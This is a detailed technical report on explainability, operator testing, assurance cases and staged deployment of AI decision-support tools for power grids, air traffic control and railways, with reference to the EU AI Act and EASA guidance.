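The AI Act imposes no general duty to explain each output to an operator. *Article 13*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A supplier whose product has no such ability could argue that "where applicable" excuses it. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes further and calls for a design that lets companies understand how the system works, but a recital only helps to interpret the law.

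According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system recommends. Because these requirements concern what people can do, a correct and complete display is not enough to show that a product meets them.

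Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because an operator followed an AI recommendation therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask why. The article applies only to Annex III systems, so it normally won't cover AI for railways and air traffic control either. Other laws may give people such a right, and the exception does not affect what Articles 13 and 14 require for operators.

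Aviation guidance goes into much more detail. EASA's 2024 concept paper has nine explainability objectives for developers, authorities and investigators. They include listing who needs explanations and why, measuring confidence in the outputs, monitoring whether inputs stay inside the operating envelope, and recording data. Another ten objectives concern users. The applicant has to decide what explanation each output needs, make it clear, and match the level of detail to the task, the time available and the user's experience. An explanation counts as relevant if it helps the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. The paper suggests that explanations include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data.

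Most of the user objectives include a proposed way to show compliance. The objective that explanations must be valid, which is closest to faithfulness, is a single sentence with no proposed method, so applicants will have to devise their own tests for it. The paper also warns that some explanations rightly reduce trust, for example when they report a malfunction. Increased operator trust is therefore a poor criterion for deciding whether a system passes.

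The need for explanations depends on the level of automation. Systems that only improve existing information need nothing beyond ordinary interface design. Users do need explanations from assistants that propose options and from systems that work with a controller to resolve conflicts between aircraft. A fully autonomous system has no user to inform, but engineers and investigators still need explanations of it.

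The 2024 paper left out reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition that includes it, along with advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. The formal specifications proposed in November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

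International standards mainly supply vocabulary and methods. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes methods of explanation and the purposes they suit. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. By this definition, a list of line loadings after a switching action is not strictly an explanation, because it describes the action's effects, not the factors behind the recommendation. A statement of the condition that would change the recommendation fits the definition much better.

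### Does the model itself have to be interpretable?

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom hold that an explanation is trustworthy enough for safety only if the model is interpretable by design. Linear regression and decision trees qualify because an engineer can read the whole calculation. The group argues that regulated fields already work this way, citing a 1991 expert system for railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes. Methods that explain a model after training produce only a representation of how it works, which may not match its actual calculation.

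Their main example is SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its inputs and can mislead when the inputs are correlated. With two inputs, A and B, the share of A is

½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)],

where v is the output to expect when only the inputs in brackets are known. Suppose two parallel lines always carry the same flow, on average 60 megawatts and now 90. The model's risk score is simply the flow on line A, and it ignores line B. Anyone who knows the flow on B also knows the flow on A, so v(B) is 90, as are v(A) and v(A, B), while v(none) is 60. Each line gets a share of 15. An operator who knows that the meter on line B is broken would then distrust the recommendation for no reason. Another version of SHAP varies each input separately and correctly gives line A the full 30. To do so, it has to run the model with 90 megawatts on one line and 60 on the other,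 which never happens on this grid, and the output of a neural network for such a case may be meaningless.

Correlated inputs are a problem for readable models too. If the flows on lines A and B are always equal in the training data, the formulas "A" and "3A − 2B" give the same scores, and training could produce either one. The second is just as readable, yet it implies that more flow on line B lowers the risk. An engineer would probably notice this in a formula with two terms but might miss it in one with 200. Large decision trees are also hard to check. A tree with 20 levels can have about a million end points, so an operator could follow one path through 20 comparisons, but nobody can review the whole tree. Interpretability by design guarantees an explanation that is faithful to the model, but the model can still be wrong about the grid.

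The evidence that simple models perform worse on grids is mixed. Programs that searched a few hundred switching actions often matched trained controllers in the competitions, and a linear approximation beat neural networks at estimating voltages on distribution grids. A company should build the simple model and run it on the same scenarios before assuming that the model would perform worse. The simple model also needs no faithfulness tests, though it still needs every other test.

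Other researchers want to keep neural networks and add explanations. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, write that operators cannot understand the decisions of trained controllers. They plan to add counterfactual explanations, which show how a change in the inputs would alter the result, much like the 73-megawatt condition. They concede that current counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning are limited, and their experiments on a grid with six substations tested the controllers but not any explanations. EASA also allows added explanations, but the methods it lists come mainly from image recognition. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues likewise find that research has paid less attention to the tables and time series that railways use than to images.

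Adding explanations does not reduce the system's performance, but testers have to check again after every retraining that the explanations are faithful. Explanations can also take too long to compute. An exact SHAP calculation for 30 inputs covers 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, so practical versions use approximations, which introduce errors.

A third approach relies little on explaining the model's reasoning. The GridOptions tool shows operators the advantages and disadvantages of each of its plans and checks the plans with a power-flow calculation, so operators can compare them without knowing how the program found them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* counts this comparison as a form of explainability, but adds that the tool still lacks measures of uncertainty and reliability. It also suggests letting operators enter their own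 plans beside the recommended ones, and warning them when a recommended action is new to them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) makes a related argument that AI tools that aviation organisations use may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

Simulating an action's consequences can replace explaining the model's reasoning only if the simulation is accurate and, like a run-time guard, uses data independent of the model's. A short simulation can also make a good action look pointless. For example, a controller trained to maximise reward over a week may split a substation at noon to prepare for the evening peak, but a ten-minute forecast would show no benefit. The company would then have to simulate the whole afternoon, which adds uncertainty.

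Good test results are a weak substitute for an explanation, because an operator who knows that 99 per cent of recommendations are sound still can't tell whether the current one is an exception. EASA treats evidence that a model performs as intended as a precondition for explaining it, and requires developers to provide explanations at every level of automation.

The Alstom position is most convincing where nobody can check an output before it does harm, as with interlocking. An operator can test a switching recommendation with an independent power-flow calculation in 90 seconds, so simulated consequences and a tested condition for changing the advice are probably enough for the operator's decision, even if the model is a neural network. An engineer who has to find out why the same model recommends a harmful split between 73 and 76 megawatts needs more. In a decision tree, the engineer could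 find the faulty comparison and correct it, whereas the usual remedy for a neural network is to retrain it on more cases like these and repeat the tests.

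## Testing explanations with operators

An explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation, or it can be accurate and still not help the operator decide. Testers can check accuracy with the model alone, but they need qualified operators to check whether an explanation helps. Because these operators have little time, testers should fix inaccurate explanations before trials begin.

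### Is the explanation true to the model?

Running the model just below and just above a threshold tests only explanations that name one, like the 73-megawatt condition. Many explanations instead rank the inputs by importance. A deletion test checks such a ranking:

1. Replace the top-ranked input with a typical value and run the model again.
2. Record how far the model's score for the recommended action falls.
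3. Repeat with the top two inputs, the top three, and so on.
4. Do the same with inputs picked at random.

Suppose the score for splitting a substation is 6 points higher than the score for doing nothing. Replacing the three highest-ranked inputs cuts this lead to 1 point, while replacing three random inputs cuts it only to 5. This shows that the model relies on the highest-ranked inputs. If both replacements cut the lead to 5, the ranking would be no better than chance.

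Like one version of SHAP, this test can give the model a grid that could not exist. It can also miss the importance of duplicate inputs. If the score depends on the higher of two meter readings for the same line, and both meters read 90, replacing just one reading with a lower value doesn't change the score. Testers should therefore also delete inputs that carry the same information together, as a group.

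A stability test compares the explanations for nearly identical inputs. If the flow on a line changes from 92.0 to 92.1 megawatts and the model's scores barely move, the list of the five most important inputs should barely change either. Testers should leave out pairs of inputs for which the model's decision changes, because the explanation should then change too. They should also explain the same input several times, since methods that rely on random sampling can produce different explanations each time. But an explanation that always lists line A is stable even if the model does not use line A. Testers can detect this problem by scrambling the model's learned parameters and generating the explanations again. If the explanations look the same, they do not describe the model.

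Some suppliers explain a neural network with a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that they train to copy the network's choices. Testers measure how often the two agree on new cases. If the network does nothing in 950 of 1,000 steps, a tree that always does nothing agrees with it 95 per cent of the time but explains none of its actions. Testers learn much more from the agreement on the other 50 steps, which is zero for this tree. A tree can also agree for the wrong reason, for instance by using the time of day where the network uses the load. The two would then make different choices on a public holiday with low evening demand.

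Testers need to separately check the reasons a language-model agent writes for its decisions. If the agent rejects a plan "because line C is out for repair", testers can change the data to show line C in service and run the agent several more times. If it keeps rejecting the plan, the stated reason probably did not cause the rejection.

Explanations can also help an attacker, as Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, found.

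### When SHAP reports influences that do not exist

In the earlier example of two parallel lines, SHAP gave half the credit to a line that the model ignored. Inputs that are only loosely correlated can produce a stranger result. Suppose a model's risk score is F, the flow on a line minus its average, in megawatts. The model also receives W, the output of a nearby wind farm minus its average, but ignores it. F and W vary by similar amounts and have a correlation of 0.8, so someone who knows only W would estimate F as 0.8 × W.

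Today W is 20, but a factory is consuming the extra power, so F is 0 and the risk score is 0. With v as the score to expect when only the inputs in brackets are known,

v(none) = 0, v(F) = 0, v(W) = 16, v(F, W) = 0.

The two shares are

W: ½[v(W) − v(none)] + ½[v(F, W) − v(F)] = ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 = 8,

F: ½[v(F) − v(none)] + ½[v(F, W) − v(W)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−16) = −8.

The operator reads that strong wind is raising the risk and the line flow is lowering it, and might curtail the wind farm for no reason. A deletion test reveals the mistake, because changing W leaves the score at 0. The version of SHAP that varies each input separately is also correct here, giving both inputs a share of 0. Another option is to report a combined share for the correlated inputs, which is also 0 here.

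Railways face the same problem. *Explaining Decision-Making in Railway Route Decision Using SHAP And Machine Learning* applies SHAP to inputs such as track changes and train status, which may well depend on each other. Evaluators should ask which version of SHAP such a tool uses and how strongly its inputs are correlated.

### Designing a control-room experiment

Operators should work through comparable scenarios under three conditions: without AI, with the AI system's advice alone, and with advice and an explanation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment without the advice-only condition, run in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had procedures on a screen, and the other also had a box with the AI system's suggestions and the root cause of the predicted failure. Any improvement in the second group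 could therefore come from the suggestions or the stated causes. A company with enough operators could add a fourth condition, in which the advice comes with an equally long and well-presented but uninformative explanation, to test whether the explanation's content matters.

The scenarios should match the time pressure of the real work. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, to think aloud during two control-room sessions. Forecasts became more certain as real time approached, but the operators had less time to decide. An explanation that helps an operator compare plans for tomorrow may therefore be useless five minutes before an overload, so the two situations need separate tests.

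Some of the advice in the test has to be wrong, and some of the wrong advice should come with a convincing explanation. If 1 recommendation in 100 is bad in real use, ten operators who each receive 20 recommendations will see about two bad ones between them. Raising the share to one in five gives 40 bad recommendations, but operators who see that many errors become suspicious and catch more than they would at work. A reasonable compromise is to start with a long run of good advice and then insert errors at unpredictable points. Testers should report each operator's response to the first error separately, because it is closest to what would happen in the control room.

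| Measure | Method |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | Simulate the operator's final action and check for overloads, N-1 violations and cost |
| Wrong advice caught | Wrong recommendations refused or corrected / all wrong recommendations |
| Correct advice refused | Correct recommendations refused / all correct recommendations |
| Time | From the alarm to the operator's instruction, with missed deadlines counted separately |
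| Workload | A questionnaire after each scenario, and performance on a second task such as answering calls |
| Trust against reliability | The operator's estimate of how often the advice is right, minus the actual share |

If operators believe that 95 per cent of recommendations are sound during heavy loading, but only 87 per cent are, an explanation that lowers their estimate has worked.

### More acceptance, no better decisions

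Suppose operators see 100 recommendations in each condition, 20 of them wrong:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All recommendations accepted | 74% | 90% |
| Right decisions | 74% | 74% |

A supplier could advertise the rise in acceptance from 74 to 90 per cent, although the operators did not make more correct decisions. Bad recommendations would be rarer in real use than in the test. If 1 recommendation in 100 is bad, and the costs are those assumed earlier (€500,000 for accepting a bad one and €20,000 for refusing a good one), the expected cost per recommendation is €6,460 without the explanation and €6,480 with it. The costs are so close because the saving from refusing fewer good recommendations almost equals the loss from accepting more bad ones.

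*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, conducted outside control rooms, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, the teams of people and AI were no more accurate than when people saw only the system's answer and confidence.

Showing people more of the AI system's output can have a similarly one-sided effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on the 76 it had answered wrongly.

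One possible reason is that people do not read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations. Testers should therefore record how long operators spend on each explanation, because rewriting it will not help if operators ignore it.

Results were more encouraging in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025), where participants' joint performance with an AI system improved after they were told about a specific weakness of the system. In training, a grid company could tell operators, for example, that their assistant does badly when a certain substation loses its meters. Haag's meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support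 affect human task performance*, describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with improvements in some studies and negligible or negative effects in others, so a company has little basis for assuming that its own explanations will help.

### Tests with grid operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant grid study. It took place in TenneT's control room, where operators use the GridOptions tool to plan for congestion up to 24 hours ahead. All eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators, completed a guided walkthrough of 11 small tasks and a questionnaire about trust. Three of them then worked through broader tasks on their own and rated workload and usability.

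| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the walkthrough | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (low is good) | 0 | 3 |

These scores show that the operators can use the tool. Four of the eight completed the walkthrough without help, and nobody failed a task. The workload score is much weaker evidence, because Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three raters for their excellent results in the walkthrough. The researchers also point out that a more stressful situation might have given a different result.

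Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not include any poor advice from the AI system, so it cannot show whether operators would catch it. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of the substation with the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions were needed. This saves time with familiar plans, but an operator who skips the drawing by habit might miss an unusual or faulty action. A follow-up test could include such an action in the drawing to see whether operators notice it.

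Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States designed an experiment closer to the one described above. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* used a replica of a control room, a simulated 118-bus grid and seven scenarios of varying difficulty. The participant solved each scenario with and without AI recommendations, on different days. The team measured completion time, the amount of switching and redispatch, remaining violations of operating limits, and workload, partly from variations in heart rate. They also asked about trust in the ordinary written procedures, which provides a baseline for the AI system's trust score.

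Only one person took part in this pilot. He was generally slower with the recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heart-rate data suggested a higher workload with the AI system on every type of measure in three of six scenarios, and a lower workload in one. The team dropped a seventh scenario from this analysis because the participant solved it from memory. Scenarios that appear twice therefore need to be disguised, for example by renaming substations or rotating the map.

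### Air traffic controllers and their own style

The SESAR project MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice they can understand and to advice that resembles their own solutions. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system with both qualities "Perfect AI". Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, each worked through 18 short runs in which an AI system recommended a new heading for one aircraft.

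The advice imitated the controller's own style or the group's average style, or came from an optimiser that ignored both. The display showed only the new heading, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with the diagram and a written explanation. The 18 runs covered two conflicts for each of the nine combinations of advice and display.

The fuller displays had no significant overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable. Westin and colleagues suggest that the added information showed how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft, so controllers who preferred a different distance noticed the mismatch and changed the heading. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the recommended one typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.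 Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers make an informed decision, which sometimes means rejecting the advice.

Imitating a controller's style had mixed results. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with the optimiser's, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimiser's. The optimiser's target distance also differed, at 10.5 nautical miles in the Swedish scenario and 6.6 in the Italian one. The personal advice was only a rough imitation because the team had too little data to train a model for each controller. They instead looked for patterns in six repetitions of each conflict, in which most controllers had varied their solutions.

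None of the three types of advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiment measured preferences more than judgment. Advice that copies a controller's style may also copy the controller's bad habits, in which case high acceptance would be a warning sign. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to the tool but reluctant to act on its proposals without inspecting them. Their reluctance is reassuring for safety, but a test has to include the time the inspection takes.

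A second project, ARTIMATION, compared three displays of an algorithm's solutions to air traffic conflicts. It had 21 participants, about half experienced controllers and half students near the end of their training. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed participants a conflict for 45 seconds, then the algorithm's solution for up to a minute, and then had them draw their own solution. The plain display gave only the algorithm's solution. A heat map added the safe and dangerous paths the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard showed the steps over time with alternative solutions.

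All the experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its solution at 4.0 with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. These differences were not significant, and a separate table in the paper gives nearly equal scores for all three displays. Neither set of scores shows that the explanations improved understanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays either.

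Students trusted the solutions more than experts did and found all the displays more acceptable. A company that tests with students because operators are busy may get results that are too favourable. Several participants thought the explanations would be more useful in training and planning than during live traffic, which fits EASA's view that users can rely on what they learned beforehand when time is short. Participants said in a questionnaire whether they agreed with the solution, but their answers don't show whether they were right.

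### Railways and AI4REALNET

Published experiments that test AI explanations with qualified railway dispatchers are hard to find. Charles (2014) compared three types of tool for replanning traffic in station areas. Participants with an automated tool managed the station more efficiently, but those with a simple list understood the task better. This suggests that a company should measure understanding separately from performance, because a dispatcher who has lost track of the plan will struggle when the tool fails. Charles chose people with no knowledge of signalling, so the results may not hold for dispatchers, whose experience could make up for a poor display.

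Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) found that traffic controllers' workload rose in a Dutch simulation of automated train operation because the information from the automated trains did not fit the controllers' existing systems and procedures. An explanation on a separate screen could have the same effect, so trials should use the dispatchers' normal workstations. Schneider (2026) proposes a dispatching aid that uses fixed rules instead of a trained model and lets dispatchers inspect its reasons. It was piloted in five Flatland scenarios, but simulated trains cannot show whether dispatchers find those reasons useful.

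AI4REALNET planned operator trials for all three networks, but its CORDIS-published report for the period to September 2025 gives no results from operators. Bessa scheduled the integration of the project's software for April 2026. The GridOptions evaluation, which acknowledges the project's EU funding, is the closest thing so far to a published operator trial. When results from the validation campaigns appear, an evaluator should look first for how many wrong recommendations operators received and what share they caught.

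### What small samples cannot show

If eight operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all of them catch it, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of missing such an error is still 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31 per cent. Eight decisions therefore give little evidence of how operators will handle the next thousand. TenneT's eight senior operators are all of the tool's current users, so their average trust score describes that whole group, but it gives little evidence of how much future users will trust the tool.

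Comparing two displays takes more data. If operators catch 60 per cent of errors without an explanation and 80 per cent with one, a trial needs about 82 independent wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a careful operator catches most errors and a careless one misses most. If each operator sees m errors and the correlation between their results is r, the required number grows by a factor of

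1 + (m − 1)r.

If each operator sees eight wrong recommendations and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2.4, and the trial needs about 25 operators per condition. If every operator works under both conditions, differences in how careful they are largely cancel out, and about nine operators may be enough. Each would then see 16 wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each operator would have to review 80 in total, which takes almost seven hours at five minutes each. Nine operators would also be too few if the explanation helped some and confused others.

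Measuring many outcomes also makes chance findings more likely. The MAHALO team split the controllers by their preferred distance and compared how the two groups responded to the optimiser's advice. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and scenario allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would appear significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The team reports 11 significant differences. Some are probably real, but nobody can tell which without a new experiment. A company should name its main measure before the trial, and the best candidate is the share of wrong advice caught.

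A trial of a few hours also cannot show how operators behave after months of mostly good advice. The controllers in the ARTIMATION study warned that people who come to trust such a tool may stop checking its suggestions and lose their skills. The company can look for this by repeating the test, with new errors, in the operators' regular simulator training.

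## Judging the evidence and releasing in stages

After the operator trials, the network company has simulation results, proofs, attack tests and data on how people used the system. These results rarely all agree, and someone has to decide whether the system may be used in the control room and what it may do there. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to its evidence, so that other people can check the decision. Releasing the system in stages limits the damage if the decision is wrong.

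### An assurance case for a grid assistant

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* sets out an assurance case for Project Bluebird's simulation of British airspace. A goal claim states what the argument has to establish, and the context defines the terms in that claim. Property claims divide the goal into narrower statements, each with its own evidence. The team also records its assumptions and why it chose its measures. It uses the case to list the evidence it still has to produce, and does not yet claim that the simulation has passed.

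For a hypothetical grid assistant, the goal claim might be "Version 3.1 is safe enough to recommend remedies for overloads, within the written operating envelope, while an operator approves every action." Results for version 3.0 do not support this claim, and the claim does not cover a system that acts without an operator's approval.

| Hazard | Evidence | Gap | Decision by the head of grid operations |
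|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses an overload | 2 misses in 628 simulated overloads, so below 1% | The simulator leaves out voltage problems | Accepts the gap; existing voltage alarms stay in service |
| A recommendation overloads another line | No errors in 700 recommendations on summer days or 150 on winter evenings | 150 results support a limit of only 2%, and the criterion is 1% | Removes winter evenings from the envelope |
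| The assistant relies on a false meter reading | 9 bad recommendations in 60 tests | None; the fault is known | Refuses release until the supplier fixes the fault and repeats the test |
| The operator accepts bad advice | Operators caught 80% of wrong recommendations | The trial lasted one day | Accepts the gap for six months, then requires a new trial |

Whoever accepts a gap in the evidence needs the authority to refuse it and should answer for the consequences. A project manager with a launch date to meet is a poor choice. Each acceptance should record who approved it and when it expires, because a gap that is tolerable during a trial can otherwise become permanent.

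### Published methods and the problem of one-sided argument

The best-known method for assuring machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It combines ready-made argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence during development. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. The reward influences which situations such a system explores, and therefore what data it learns from, so evidence about the data overlaps with evidence about the training. The paper's worked example is a delivery vehicle, and a demonstration with a physical robot was still to come. A grid company would have to work out much of the evidence for its own network.

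Critics object that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of this confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that the concern is natural but says the team should search at every step for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument. The team can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe.

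*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a winter evening on which the grid assistant missed several overloads. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the assistant and the test simulator used the same wrong line limits, for example, the 628 simulated overloads would no longer count as evidence.

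Teams can also dismiss defeaters too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends that they record why they raised or dismissed each doubt, how serious it is and which assumptions they made. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make an argument look rigorous.

This reply works only if someone wants the countercase to succeed. Developers who list doubts about their own product will probably list the ones they can answer. *Assurance 2.0* counts external reviewers as a good defence but notes they usually arrive late. A company can avoid this delay by having an outsider write the countercase before the main tests begin.

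### Averages and minimum thresholds

A weighted average can hide a fatal weakness. In this hypothetical comparison, two assistants receive marks out of 100:

| Test | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads detected in time | 0.3 | 98 | 82 |
| Sound recommendations | 0.3 | 97 | 80 |
| Sound recommendations despite a false reading | 0.2 | 20 | 81 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 99 | 83 |
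| Weighted average | | 82.3 | 81.4 |

A has the better average, even though it usually makes a bad recommendation when a meter is broken. Giving the third test more weight would put B ahead, but the average could then hide a different weakness. If the company requires at least 75 in every test, A fails and B passes.

Minimum thresholds also reject some good systems by chance. If a good assistant has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. If larger tests raise its chance of passing each one to 99 per cent, its chance of passing all ten rises to about 90 per cent. Using larger tests is better than forgiving one failed test, because that test might have exposed a fatal weakness. The average score is still useful for choosing among systems that meet every minimum.

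### Project Bluebird's exams

The exams that Project Bluebird borrowed from the British air traffic company NATS use minimum thresholds. New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises, then are examined on exercises they have not seen. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the version for AI in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Each AI controller handles three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector. Instructors grade four competencies and justify each grade in writing, and a certified assessor then gives the final verdicts. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass.

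| Attempt | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew partly from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimiser. Neither is a trained neural network. Hawk failed its second attempt because it was not satisfactory in safety, although it was satisfactory in the other three competencies.

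The assessors recorded no loss of separation, meaning no aircraft came too close, for either program, but they noted one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, so a slow pilot or a change in the wind does not create a conflict. Counting only losses of separation would have missed Hawk's errors, and a company that scores its AI system only by simulator outcomes can similarly reward luck.

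According to CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with a NATS researcher, one program struggled with long-term planning in the first round because its developers had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up in real time. NATS concluded that the design was sound but needed more processing power. The result still counts as a failure when deciding whether to release the program, because the control room would get the same limited version.

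Hawk's second result may also slightly overstate its ability. If both rounds used the same three exercises, its developers had already read the examiners' reports on them. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, and for people it is only a step towards more advanced training. Examiners can also assume that a person who resolves three conflicts well will cope with a similar fourth, but that assumption is much less safe for software.

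According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, current AI controllers are nearing human proficiency in routine scenarios. However, in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study published in November, working controllers watched the AI controllers Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic and often judged them to fall short of good controlling. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft catching up with another as a concern when the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The display marked the aircraft that influenced each decision, which helped the controllers find such faults, and repeated faults reduced their trust.

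### From replay to wider authority

A system that passes its tests can then move through five stages. The conditions below are examples for a grid.

| Stage | Entry condition | What the company logs | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The system meets every minimum in simulation | Inputs as they originally arrived, outputs, computing time, software version | It misses a past overload, or repeated runs give different answers |
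| Shadow operation | Engineers have explained every failure in replay | Also live data gaps and the operators' own actions | Bad recommendations exceed the limit, or a data feed fails without a warning |
| Advice to operators | False alarms and delays stay within limits; operators catch enough wrong advice in trials | Also what the screen showed, the operator's response and the reason for any refusal | An operator accepts a harmful recommendation, or stops checking them |
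| Limited action | The advice has met its criteria in every season; the run-time guard and handover have passed their tests | Also refusals by the guard, interventions and handovers | The system takes an unsafe action, or the guard refuses more often than in tests |
| Wider authority | The evidence covers the new actions and conditions | The same, separately for each new type of action | A failure in any new type of action, which returns to the previous stage |

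Recorded data cannot show the effects of decisions that operators did not make. If a grid assistant chooses a different switching action, the recorded line flows no longer apply and testers have to simulate new ones. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* explains that Project Bluebird's air traffic simulation replays aircraft outside the chosen sector and simulates those that enter it. In an early trial that Aerospace America describes, an AI controller handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the layer above.

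In the live shadow trial planned for 2026, an AI controller would receive current aircraft positions but instruct only digital copies of the aircraft. Data could flow out of the operations room but not back in. Researchers would compare the AI's decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The November study still used simulated traffic. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the technology to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

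The advice stage exists so far only as a scenario in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an undated case study. A trained neural network advises one controller, who can reject any recommendation. The network does not learn during the trial. The company records every recommendation and response, a safety officer watches, and an oversight board can halt the trial. In the scenario, the network has already passed the exams, although the published results cover only Hawk and Falcon. According to the case study, Britain has no established approval route for such a system and no precedent for the criteria for continuing or stopping the trial.

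TenneT's grid operators already use an advisory tool called GridOptions. It plans far enough ahead to give them time to check its recommendations, but its published evaluation did not test whether they would catch a bad plan. No comparable tool seems to have appeared for railway dispatching.

Limited action on a grid might mean reversible switching at three substations while the load is below 80 per cent of its peak. A good record within those limits would not justify action at other substations or at peak load, so each extension needs its own evidence.

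### What six months of shadow operation can show

Suppose a grid assistant runs in shadow operation for 26 weeks and examines the grid every five minutes. If an event occurs at an average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time t is e^(−λt). With assumed rates, the trial would contain:

| Event | Assumed rate | Expected in 26 weeks | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute step | 288 a day | 52,416 | 0 |
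| Overload that needs a remedy | 2 a week | 52 | Practically 0 |
| Such an overload with a failed meter nearby | 2 a year | 1 | 37% |
| Two lines lost within an hour | 1 in 2 years | 0.25 | 78% |
| Cascade that threatens a blackout | 1 in 20 years | 0.025 | 98% |

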